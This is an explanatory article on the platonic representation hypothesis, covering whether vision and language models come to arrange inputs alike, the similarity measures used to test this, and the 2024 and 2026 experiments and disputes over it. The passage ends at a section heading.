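# The Platonic Representation Hypothesis: Whether Vision and Language Models Come to Represent the World Alike

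## The hypothesis and the ideas needed to state it

The platonic representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks, the kind of model behind present-day artificial intelligence, arrange things internally in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one network learned only from images and another only from text. According to the hypothesis, they are approaching a shared statistical model of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a paper by four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the hypothesis its name and standard form.

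The hypothesis matters in practice because it bears on whether language alone is enough to train a capable model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that some advocates of language-only training have taken it as support. The hypothesis also bears on whether deleting the text on a subject from the training data removes a model's knowledge of that subject if photographs and diagrams of it remain.

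### One photograph and its caption

Wikipedia's article on Half Dome, a granite dome in Yosemite National Park, has a photograph captioned "Sunset over Half Dome from Glacier Point". Suppose a vision model trained without text receives the photograph, and a language model trained without images receives the caption. One input is a grid of coloured pixels and the other is a string of seven words, so it is not obvious in what sense the two models could represent them alike.

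A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which takes in numbers and computes new ones. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is the network's representation, or embedding, of that input at that layer. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. That means 768 dimensions for a mid-sized vision model and often several thousand for a language model. Within one network, inputs with similar meanings tend to have points that are close together. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model in which the point for "dog" is close to those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

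We can compare two networks by how each arranges many points relative to one another, but not by their individual coordinates. The seventeenth number in one network's list has no connection with the seventeenth in the other's, and the lists usually differ in length. Given photographs of Half Dome, another Yosemite cliff and a bowl of soup, a vision model will presumably place the two cliffs near each other and the soup far away. If a language model does the same with the three captions, the two models agree on the arrangement even though they share no coordinates or inputs.

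Huh and colleagues define their terms along these lines. A model's kernel is the table of similarities between all pairs of items according to that model, and representational alignment is the degree to which two such tables resemble each other. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". (AI researchers also use "alignment" for the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, which is a separate subject.)

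This is also why the comparison needs captioned images. A vision model cannot process a caption and a language model cannot process a photograph, so the two tables cover different inputs, matched row by row. Row 12 of the first table concerns photograph 12, and row 12 of the second concerns the caption somebody wrote for that photograph. The pairs are used only in the test, so neither model learns from them which caption belongs to which image.

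### The models and the test set

The usual vision model in these comparisons is DINOv2, which Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained at Meta on a large curated collection of images without text. It was trained to give matching embeddings to different crops of the same photograph. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it.

Both methods rely on positive pairs, which are pairs of inputs that the method treats as belonging together. For DINOv2, the pair is two crops of one photograph. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) describes next-token prediction in the same way, with the beginning of a document and its continuation as the pair.

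CLIP, a third kind of model, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder (an encoder is any network that turns inputs into embeddings). OpenAI trained the two together on captioned images from the web, so that each image's embedding lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Because this training explicitly aligns images with text, a high score between CLIP's image encoder and a language model is weaker evidence of spontaneous convergence than the same score for DINOv2. CLIP therefore serves mostly as a point of comparison.

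The captioned images come from *WIT* (Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 37.6 million image-text examples from Wikipedia in 108 languages, covering 11.5 million different images. The Half Dome example is also from that paper. The researchers dropped maps, tiny icons and placeholder pictures, kept only a few of the many flags and logos, and then had human raters check a sample. The raters judged that 92.2% of the English captions printed beneath images described the image perfectly.

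Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pairs from this collection, which later authors call WIT-1024, and ran them through five vision models and 11 language models of various sizes. At every layer they reduced each item to a single point. For images they used the class token, which gathers information about the whole picture, and for captions they averaged over all tokens. The last token of the caption alone gave no strong signal. They then counted how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model were also among its ten nearest in the other. Nobody knows beforehand which layers of a vision model and a language model should match, so they computed this score for every pair of layers and kept the highest.

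WIT-1024 is a small test that favours the hypothesis, because each image has exactly one caption and each caption one image. Outside such a set, a picture can have countless descriptions, each of which could fit countless other pictures. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected in Quanta Magazine that the images and texts in this set contain very similar information by design, and that most data does not carry over so easily from one form to another. He pointed out that people still visit art museums although they could stay at home with the catalogue. Even in the Half Dome pair, the caption omits the colours of the sky and the shape of the rock, and the name of the viewpoint does not appear in the image.

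### Four claims in one

Huh and colleagues claim that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they differ in training objective, data and modality (the kind of data, here images or text). In their explanation, a camera turns the real world, Z, into an image, X, and a writer turns it into a text, Y. Both are projections of Z, roughly as a shadow is a projection of an object. A network that models the images well enough and another that models the texts well enough would each have to recover the structure of Z, and so would end up resembling each other. They expect larger models and more varied data and tasks to drive this convergence.

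The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know the world only from shadows on the wall. Here the shadows are the training data, and "reality" means only the joint distribution over the events in the world that give rise to the data, that is, which events occur together and how often.

The hypothesis contains several claims, and evidence for one often does not support the next, so it helps to name each one.

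1. The chance claim: a vision model and a language model arrange images and their captions more alike than they would if someone had shuffled the captions.
2. The growth claim: this agreement rises as the models become more capable.
3. The completeness claim: the rise tends toward full agreement, and does not level off somewhere well below it.
4. The reality claim: the arrangement at which the models arrive is a statistical model of the world behind the data.

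It is a large step from claiming that agreement between models grows to claiming that it will become complete. The best score between images and text in the 2024 experiment was 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference still to be explained. They also limit the claim of complete agreement, because two models cannot reach the same representation if their inputs carry different information. For example, a photograph cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a text may fail to convey a total solar eclipse. As a starting point for a more careful version, they suggest that agreement is limited by the information common to both inputs and by the capacity of each model. How large a concession this is depends on how much information pictures and text share, which is an empirical question.

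The reality claim needs another kind of support, because models could agree completely for other reasons. Much the same people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so two models might converge on human habits of attention. Huh and colleagues mention a related worry, that researchers tend to favour designs that mimic human reasoning and so steer their models toward human-like representations. Two vision models trained on the same images might also agree because both have picked up the quirks of that collection, but this explanation is much less plausible for a vision model and a language model whose data share only their subject matter.

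### Where the idea came from

The reasoning behind the hypothesis is older than its name and began in machine translation, where it was applied to two languages instead of two modalities. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word embeddings separately on English and Spanish text and noticed that the words for numbers and for animals formed similar shapes in both spaces. They fitted one linear map, essentially a rotation with some scaling, on 5,000 word pairs from a dictionary. When they applied it to other English words, the correct Spanish word was among the five closest candidates about 75% of the time. They attributed this to concepts that all common languages share because they are grounded in the real world, such as that a cat is smaller than a dog.

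In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) found the rotation without the dictionary, using only the shapes of the two clouds of points. On an English-Italian benchmark, their method reached 66.2% accuracy, against 63.7% for the best method that learned from known translations. This suggests that the arrangement of points can be distinctive enough to reveal what each point stands for, at least when both sides are text.

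Vision researchers used another method, called model stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, cut image classifiers in two and attached the lower layers of one to the upper layers of another. When the two parts were joined directly, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of images, as expected if the two networks' coordinates do not correspond. With a simple trained layer between the parts, hybrids cut after the first layer matched the intact network's error rate of 43%. Hybrids cut after the fifth layer did worse, with 65% error when the lower layers came from a network trained on different photographs.

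Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to choose between two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks with different starting values, data or tasks end up with incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, successful networks all learn roughly the same representations. If so, the lower layers of one good network should work in another with little loss of performance, and a weak network should improve when given the lower layers of a better one. Both predictions held up in their experiments, which covered image classifiers of matching architecture. Huh and colleagues extended the scenario to cover language as well as vision, and added that the shared representation is one of reality.

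### The parties in 2026

The main parties to the debate accept the chance claim. They differ over what the models agree on and how far the agreement goes.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger models can score higher on the usual measures merely because they are larger. After correcting for this, they kept only a narrower hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian. It holds that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

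Koepke and colleagues, among them Efros, argue that vision and language models share only coarse structure. Both kinds of model separate cars from dogs, but a vision model may place two cars close together because they are in the same pose, and a language model because they are the same make. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the perceptual world particular to each kind of organism, and speak of overlapping Umwelten where the MIT group speaks of one reality. They disagree with the EPFL group partly over what counts as local. Gröger and colleagues count an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 as local. Koepke and colleagues count them as coarse, because they are the nearest one per cent or so, and the ten nearest among a million items would be much more similar.

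Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of the dispute is of this kind. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on all neighbours, but the reverse does not hold, so a test of neighbours is weaker. In their analysis, the original hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, on all distances, but its evidence comes from one of the weaker tests. They consider convergence beyond neighbourhoods an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) largely agrees with the EPFL group that relations between items converge and distances do not, but finds such relations across the whole set of items as well as among close neighbours.

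Balestriero and LeCun address the completeness claim by proving that, under idealised conditions, encoders trained separately on different modalities learn exactly the same arrangement if the positive pairs in each modality are two observations of one scene, such as two photographs or two independent descriptions of it. Ordinary language models do not meet this condition because both halves of each pair come from a single document. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why these models agree only partly with vision models. On this view, full agreement depends more on the choice of training pairs than on capability, which considerably changes the 2024 hypothesis.

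The four MIT researchers still defend the hypothesis. Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that cases of convergence are more compelling than cases without it, because science looks for universals. Efros, who has advised three of the four, said in the same article, "I think they're wrong, but that's what science is about."

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a separate, philosophical objection to the reality claim. It argues that measuring how two sets of embeddings vary together cannot settle what the embeddings are about. Philosophers of mind call this the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on a dark night, its correlation with both does not determine whether it stands for "horse" or for "horse or cow". The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would require examining how a system uses its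 representations to carry out tasks.

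## How the similarity of two representations is measured

Most evidence on the hypothesis consists of scores that condense two large tables of similarities into one number. Researchers use several such scores, which depend on different features of the tables. The same two models can get a perfect score or a zero, depending on the measure and its settings.

### The kernel, and which differences should not count

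Let f be the function by which a model turns an input x into an embedding. The entry of the model's kernel for items i and j is the inner product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

In the test by Huh and colleagues, the image kernel K and the caption kernel L each cover 523,776 different pairs of items. Most experiments first scale every embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two items is then 2 − 2K(i, j), so a larger inner product means a smaller distance.

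A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to either representation leaves the score unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes that researchers commonly treat as irrelevant, including reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting the cloud of points, rescaling it uniformly and shifting it. The list also includes invertible linear maps, which are more controversial and can stretch the cloud in some directions while squeezing it in others.

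A similarity measure could reasonably disregard linear maps too. The next layer of a network usually begins by multiplying the embedding by a matrix of weights, W. Applying an invertible map A to the embeddings and replacing W with A⁻¹W would leave the output unchanged.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a similarity measure should not be invariant to all invertible linear maps. They prove that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many coordinates as there are items, provided the items' embeddings are linearly independent. OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model common in these tests, has 3,200 coordinates, and the usual test set has 1,024 items, so under the theorem's conditions every language model of that width would get the same score against DINOv2. Kornblith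 and colleagues add that the amount of variation along a direction is informative, because networks trained from different random starting values develop representations that vary most along similar directions. They conclude that a measure should instead be invariant to rotation and uniform rescaling.

### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

For each item i, let N(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in the vision model and M(i) the corresponding set in the language model. An item does not count as its own neighbour. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

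mutual-neighbour score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

The mutual nearest-neighbour score runs from 0 to 1. The best image-text score of 2024 was 0.16 with k = 10, which means that on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Despite the word "mutual", a shared neighbour counts even if the item is not among that neighbour's own nearest neighbours.

Shuffling the captions gives each neighbour in one model a k/(n − 1) chance of being among the k neighbours in the other. The average score is therefore also k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

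Rotating or rescaling a representation does not change the score, and neither does any distortion that preserves the order of distances from each item. Shi and colleagues point out that this distortion may even differ from one item to the next. However, the score does not measure how far away the neighbours are, which of them is closest, or how more distant items are arranged. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it depends directly on which 10 items, about 1% of the others, are nearest to each item. If both models sorted the items into the same tight clusters of more than ten, with the same neighbours inside each cluster, the score would be 1 even if the models placed the clusters in completely different positions relative to one another.

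### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two kernels as wholes. The first step is to centre each kernel, by subtracting the mean of its row and the mean of its column from every entry and adding back the overall mean. This removes the effect of shifting all the points together. If K′ and L′ are the centred kernels, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K′(i, j) L′(i, j) / √( Σᵢⱼ K′(i, j)² × Σᵢⱼ L′(i, j)² )

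*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets centred kernel alignment (CKA) as the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernels, each treated as one long list of numbers. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if one centred kernel is a positive multiple of the other. Kornblith and colleagues, who brought CKA into the study of neural networks, showed that it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting values, which earlier measures failed to do.

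*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains why rotation and uniform rescaling do not affect CKA. Rotation leaves every comparison between two items unchanged, and uniform rescaling multiplies the entire table by a constant, which the division cancels. Unlike the neighbour score, CKA responds to distortions that preserve only the order of the distances. For example, suppose one model places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. The three distances have the same order in both models, so the neighbours agree perfectly, but CKA is 0.90.

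CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the points vary most. Koepke and colleagues show this by writing CKA as a sum over pairs of directions, one from each model, with each pair weighted by the product of its two variances. In one comparison of DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA-3B, the three highest-variance directions in each model accounted for 27% and 31% of the models' variance, respectively, but 80% of the weight in CKA. Two models can therefore have a high CKA while disagreeing on many lower-variance directions, which may be the ones that separate similar items.

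One variant of CKA replaces the inner product with a function that falls off quickly with distance, which gives close pairs more influence. Another, called unbiased or debiased CKA, corrects the formula so that the score averages zero when the pairs are shuffled, and this score can be slightly negative.

### RSA and Procrustes distance

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions, individuals and species. It starts with the n(n − 1)/2 distances between items in each model. Each list is ranked from shortest to longest, and the score is the correlation between the two sets of ranks (Spearman's ρ):

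RSA = ρ(distances in the vision model, distances in the language model)

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives a score from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that whenever one model places A closer to B than C is to D, the other does too. The score depends only on the order of the distances, so rotation, rescaling and any distortion that preserves that order leave it unchanged. Preserving the order of all the distances is a stricter condition than preserving each item's nearest neighbours, because it includes comparisons between pairs with no item in common. Every pair has the same weight, so unrelated pairs make up most of the score in a varied collection, where they are the majority.

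Procrustes distance measures how badly one cloud of points fits onto the other. If X and Y hold the two models' centred embeddings, with one item per row, the distance is what remains after the best possible rotation or reflection Q:

d = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The distance is 0 for a perfect fit and has no fixed upper limit. Gröger and colleagues convert it into a similarity, 1 − d/‖Y‖, which is 1 for a perfect fit and can be negative for a poor one. The points in both clouds need the same number of coordinates, so a researcher has to pad the shorter embeddings with zeros or reduce the longer ones to fewer dimensions.

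Rotation, reflection and (after centring) shifts do not change the Procrustes distance. Doubling the distances between all of one model's points does change it, unless the researcher first scales both clouds to the same size. This makes it the strictest of the four measures, but not the most sensitive to detail, because it adds up errors over the whole cloud. If the large distances match, small exchanges among close neighbours increase it only a little.

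### Six items on a line

The measures can give very different results for the same two representations. Suppose a vision model places six items, A to F, at 0, 1, 3, 20, 21 and 23 on a line, and a language model places them at 0, 3, 1, 20, 23 and 21. Both models place A, B and C near 0 and D, E and F near 20, but the language model swaps B with C and E with F.

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Two nearest in both models |
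|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | B, C |
| B | A | C | A, C |
| C | B | A | A, B |
| D | E | F | E, F |
| E | D | F | D, F |
| F | E | D | D, E |

With k = 2, every item has the same two neighbours in both models, the other two members of its group, so the mutual-neighbour score is 1, against a chance level of 2/5 = 0.4. With k = 1, no item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score is 0, below the chance level of 1/5 = 0.2. With k = 3, the score is 0.83, because each set must now include an item from the other group, and the models agree on that item only half the time.

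For RSA we need all 15 distances and their ranks. Equal distances get the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Pair | Vision distance (rank) | Language distance (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 (1.5) | 3 (5.5) |
| A–C | 3 (5.5) | 1 (1.5) |
| B–C | 2 (3.5) | 2 (3.5) |
| D–E | 1 (1.5) | 3 (5.5) |
| D–F | 3 (5.5) | 1 (1.5) |
| E–F | 2 (3.5) | 2 (3.5) |
| A–D | 20 (11) | 20 (11) |
| A–E | 21 (13) | 23 (15) |
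| A–F | 23 (15) | 21 (13) |
| B–D | 19 (9) | 17 (7) |
| B–E | 20 (11) | 20 (11) |
| B–F | 22 (14) | 18 (8) |
| C–D | 17 (7) | 19 (9) |
| C–E | 18 (8) | 22 (14) |
| C–F | 20 (11) | 20 (11) |

The squared differences between the two columns of ranks add up to 152. Within each column, the squared deviations from the average rank add up to 276.5. The RSA score is therefore 1 − 152/(2 × 276.5), or 0.73.

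This apparently fairly good agreement comes entirely from the gap between the groups, which gives both models the same six short distances and the same nine long ones. For the six distances within groups, the rank correlation is −1, so the pairs that are closest in one model are the furthest apart in the other. For the nine distances between groups, it is a weak 0.24. If we shuffled the ranks at random within the short distances and within the long ones, RSA would still average 0.73.

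The gap affects CKA even more. For points on a line, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions. That correlation is 0.987 here, so CKA is 0.97. The Procrustes alignment requires no reflection. Four items are out of place by 2 each, which gives a distance of 4 and a similarity of 0.84.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses another measure, the overlap between minimum spanning trees, to look for agreement across the whole set of items. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the least total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the example, the trees share only B–C and E–F out of five links, so the score is 0.4. If the items were shuffled, the score would average 2/n, or 0.33 for these six items.

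| Measure | Score for the six items | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual neighbours, k = 1 | 0 | Any that preserve the order of distances from each item |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 2 | 1 | Any that preserve the order of distances from each item |
| Spanning-tree overlap | 0.40 | Any that preserve the order of all distances |
| RSA | 0.73 | Any that preserve the order of all distances |
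| Procrustes similarity | 0.84 | Rotation, reflection, shifts |
| Linear CKA | 0.97 | Rotation, reflection, shifts, uniform rescaling |

The two models agree on which items belong together but disagree on everything within the groups. These numbers are all correct, and they differ because the measures give different weights to the agreement and the disagreement. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the claim is about broad groups or the distinctions within them.

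### Why the 2024 study used neighbours

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend of alignment, even among models of the same modality. They note that Bansal and colleagues had the same difficulty and used model stitching instead.

They changed to neighbours mainly because they consider CKA too strict for the purpose. It counts every pair of items, including pairs for which no particular similarity seems correct, such as their example of an orange and Bill Gates. Two models might both understand fruit and software executives very well and still differ in how far apart they place an orange and Bill Gates, and it is not clear that this should count against them.

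Huh and colleagues also built CKNNA, a measure intermediate between CKA and the mutual-neighbour score, to show how the two are related. It uses the CKA formula but sums only over pairs of items i and j where j is among i's k nearest neighbours in both models. When k covers the whole set, CKNNA equals CKA. If all the remaining pairs count equally, however far apart they are, its main term reduces to the mutual-neighbour score. As Huh and colleagues lowered k, a trend that had been inconclusive became clearer and more consistent across models.

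This is a sensible argument, and they reported the weak CKA result openly. But they settled on the measure after seeing that another one gave little support, which is a reason to seek confirmation from data not used in making the choice.

The choice of measure seems to matter less when vision models are compared with one another. Huh and colleagues found that most measures correlated strongly across 78 vision models. When they compared vision models with language models, the results depended more on the measure, and also on the task the vision model had been trained for.

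### Choices an experimenter makes before any number appears

Even with a fixed measure, a score depends on a series of decisions about what to compare.

The choice of layer is probably the most consequential. Every layer has its own representation, so a vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 offer 384 possible comparisons. Researchers commonly compute all of them and report the highest score. Huh and colleagues took this idea from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares neural networks with brain recordings, and their search also included an entry that joined features from several layers. Gröger and colleagues cite examples of such searches from 2017 to 2025. But the highest of many scores tends to be high even for unrelated models, and this effect grows with the number of layers. One precaution is to select the layers on one sample and report the score on another. Koepke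 and colleagues do something similar in part of their work, selecting layers with five images per category and computing the reported score with 15.

An experimenter must also decide how to combine a language model's representations of a caption's tokens into a single vector. Huh and colleagues averaged them, but also tried putting each caption into a prompt that asked the model to complete a description of the image, then using the last token's representation. The trends were similar, but the scores were slightly lower. This choice changes the representation even when the model and captions stay the same.

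Huh and colleagues truncate embedding values above the 95th percentile before comparing distances, because transformers, the type of network behind most of these models, tend to have a few coordinates with extremely large values. Later papers describe the threshold differently. Shi and colleagues give one threshold for an entire model, while Koepke and colleagues describe one for each coordinate. Truncation also weakens the invariances described above. It acts on individual coordinates, so its effect depends on where the axes lie, and rotating the embeddings beforehand can change the final score, although rotating them afterward cannot.

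The number of neighbours, k, sets how close two items must be to count as neighbours. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B on WIT-1024, Koepke and colleagues report a score of 0.135 with k = 10 and 0.058 with k = 1, which means that only about 59 of the 1,024 items had the same nearest neighbour in both models. If k is large enough to include all the other items, the score is 1 for any two models.

The number of items, n, matters for the same reason. With k fixed, a larger gallery makes the test finer, so scores from galleries of different sizes are not comparable unless the researcher accounts for the difference.

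Finally, the measured similarity depends on the captions. Huh and colleagues used a language model to condense detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and found that longer captions gave higher agreement between language and vision models. Captions also affect agreement between language models. Koepke and colleagues found an RSA of 0.75 between two language models from different families on the original Wikipedia captions, but 0.92 to 0.99 between pairs of language models on captions that Google's Gemini wrote for the same images. A low score between images and text may therefore be partly due to short or uninformative captions rather than a difference in how the models represent what the pictures show.

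### Arrangement and ability

All of these measures compare how two models arrange a set of inputs, not what either model can do with the inputs. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity, which concerns the layers inside a network, from functional similarity, which concerns its outputs, and stress that neither guarantees the other.

Klabunde and colleagues consider representational measures unsuitable for comparing outputs, because each output coordinate has a fixed meaning. For example, suppose two image classifiers give identical outputs, except that one swaps the probabilities for "cat" and "dog". Each of the measures above would give a perfect score, since reordering the coordinates doesn't affect it, even though the classifiers disagree about every cat and dog.

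A low similarity score does not prove that two models differ in ability. If a linear map stretches some directions of a representation and the next layer reverses the stretching, CKA can fall sharply while every output stays the same. A model may also encode a fact in a direction with so little variance that it barely affects the distances between items, yet a later layer can still extract it.

For a vision model and a language model, similar representations are even weaker evidence of similar abilities. A perfect score would mean that photographs and their captions form the same pattern in the two models. That shared pattern would not enable the language model to process a photograph. The score also would not show that the language model could answer a question about something that only the photograph contains, or that either model uses the pattern when it produces an output.

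## Whether better language models agree more with vision models

Researchers can test the growth claim by scoring models of differing ability on how good they are and how closely each agrees with a model of the other modality. If the claim is right, the two scores rise together. Huh and colleagues found such a rise in 2024. Two groups repeated the test in 2026 with newer language models. One found that the rise had levelled off, and the other found that it continues where the captions describe the pictures well.

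### The 2024 experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared vision models with one another, which needs no captions because the models can all process the same pictures. They tested 78 models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, training only a linear classifier on each model's embeddings for each task. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by performance and measured how much the models within each group agreed on the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 pictures from Places-365, a collection of photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another.

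This result is probably less general than it sounds. Of the 78 models, 61 were ResNets, an older type of network, and many of these had learned from synthetic pictures, each from a different set. The weak models may have differed from one another as much because of their unusual training data as because of their weakness.

Huh and colleagues compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision models of several sizes. The vision models had been trained in five ways: by classifying labelled photographs, by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, by DINOv2's method, by CLIP's method, and by CLIP's method followed by further training on labels. They measured language ability in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, on four million tokens from a collection of web pages. Lower is better, so they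 plotted 1 minus this number so that higher values meant better models.

Agreement on WIT-1024 rose roughly linearly with this score. Better vision models also tended to agree more with language models. CLIP agreed with them more than the vision models trained without text did, as expected from its training, but its agreement fell after further training on labels. This fall suggests that agreement depends on what a model was trained to do as well as on how good it is.

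The best score was only 0.16, so the whole trend covers a small part of the scale, and modest changes in the captions or the method could affect it substantially.

Huh and colleagues then tested whether language models that agree more with DINOv2 also score higher on tests that people care about more than bits per byte. They added newer models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and used two benchmarks: HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the sensible continuation of a description of an everyday event, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. HellaSwag scores rose linearly with agreement. GSM8K scores rose more abruptly, with the gains concentrated among the models that agreed most with DINOv2.

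Huh and colleagues found higher agreement with longer captions for a given set of models. This is separate from the claim that agreement grows from weaker models to stronger ones, because better captions could raise every model's score equally and leave that slope unchanged. Whether better captions also change the slope became the main issue in 2026.

Later checks support the trend among the models of that period, at least for neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* applies the correction for chance and model size by Gröger and colleagues to 204 pairs, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. Within a family of language models, agreement on neighbours generally rises with size, and larger vision models also tend to agree more. But the rise flattens if a shared neighbour counts in full only when both models place it at the same relative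 distance. The 12 language models belong to the same three older families that Huh and colleagues used, so the result confirms the trend only for those families.

### Fifty-five language models

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend holds for newer models. They reran the original procedure on WIT-1024 with 55 language models, 19 from the 2024 study and 36 more recent. The recent ones included Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 3, Phi-4, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and several models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The vision models were four sizes of DINOv2.

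They kept HellaSwag and GSM8K, measured bits per byte on Wikitext (a set of Wikipedia articles), and added three benchmarks: ARC (school science questions), MMLU (general-knowledge questions from many subjects), and LogiQA2 (logical reasoning problems). They considered the additions necessary because recent models score so close to the top on HellaSwag that it hardly separates them any more.

For each benchmark, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 19 older models, predicting agreement from the benchmark score. They then used this line, without refitting it, to predict the agreement of the recent models, and measured its success by

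R² = 1 − Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)²

Here aᵢ is the agreement of recent model i with the vision model, âᵢ is the line's prediction, and ā is the average agreement of the recent models. The value is 1 if the line predicts perfectly, 0 if it does only as well as predicting ā for every model, and negative if it does worse. The table gives averages over the four sizes of DINOv2. "Base" models were trained only to predict text, and "post-trained" models were trained further, for example to follow instructions.

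| Benchmark | 19 older models | 36 recent models | Recent base models | Recent post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| ARC | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

The line fitted to the older models still has some predictive value for the 36 recent models on Wikitext and HellaSwag, but none on the other four benchmarks. The failure on ARC is probably the most telling, because the line fitted the older models well there. On GSM8K, MMLU and LogiQA2, it accounted for less than half of the variation even among the older models, so the trend was weaker to begin with.

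One possible explanation is that post-training changes a model's representations in ways unrelated to vision. To check this, Koepke and colleagues added some models to the original 36 and split the recent models into 25 base and 20 post-trained ones. The line failed for the base models too, so post-training cannot be the whole explanation. The split also weakens the case that the trend partly continues, because R² within each group is negative on Wikitext and HellaSwag as well. This can happen if the line captures a difference between the two groups but not the differences within each group.

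However, a negative R² shows only that the old line is wrong for the new models. Agreement may still be growing, but with a gentler slope or from a lower starting point. Suppose the old line predicts agreement of 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20 for three new models, and their actual scores are 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15. The better models still agree more with the vision model, in the predicted order, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores is 1. But R² is −24, because the errors are large compared with the differences among the three actual scores.

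The evidence for an actual plateau comes from the plots. Recent models that outperform Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the older set, do not agree more with DINOv2 than it does, and on some benchmarks the scores seem to level off or fall. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the analysis with RSA and CKA, corrected for chance. Their smoothed curves, which assume no particular shape, flatten on all six benchmarks over the range that the recent models cover. Under both measures, the old line fails on every benchmark, including HellaSwag (R² of −0.26 for RSA and −0.42 for CKA) and Wikitext (−0.07 and −0.31). The RSA result is stronger evidence, because the older models had a clear trend on HellaSwag and Wikitext that the newer ones did not continue. The CKA result adds little, since even the older models showed hardly any trend under that measure.

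Koepke and colleagues found a further limit when they looked for neighbours among a million Wikipedia images instead of 1,024. With ten neighbours per item, the differences between weaker and stronger language models shrank and the trend disappeared. It came back when they raised the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, about the proportion used in the original test. Stronger language models therefore seem to agree more with vision models only about fairly broad neighbourhoods.

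The evidence is less clear for video and audio. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement with a video model rose slightly with language ability, but agreement with an audio model did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reports that, across 143 pairs, agreement rises with model size for video much as it does for images. The two video results are hard to compare because the first study ranks models by performance and the second by size within a family. Koepke and colleagues suspect that the audio captions are too terse, and the captions for the WIT-1024 images may be too.

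### Better captions and a stronger trend

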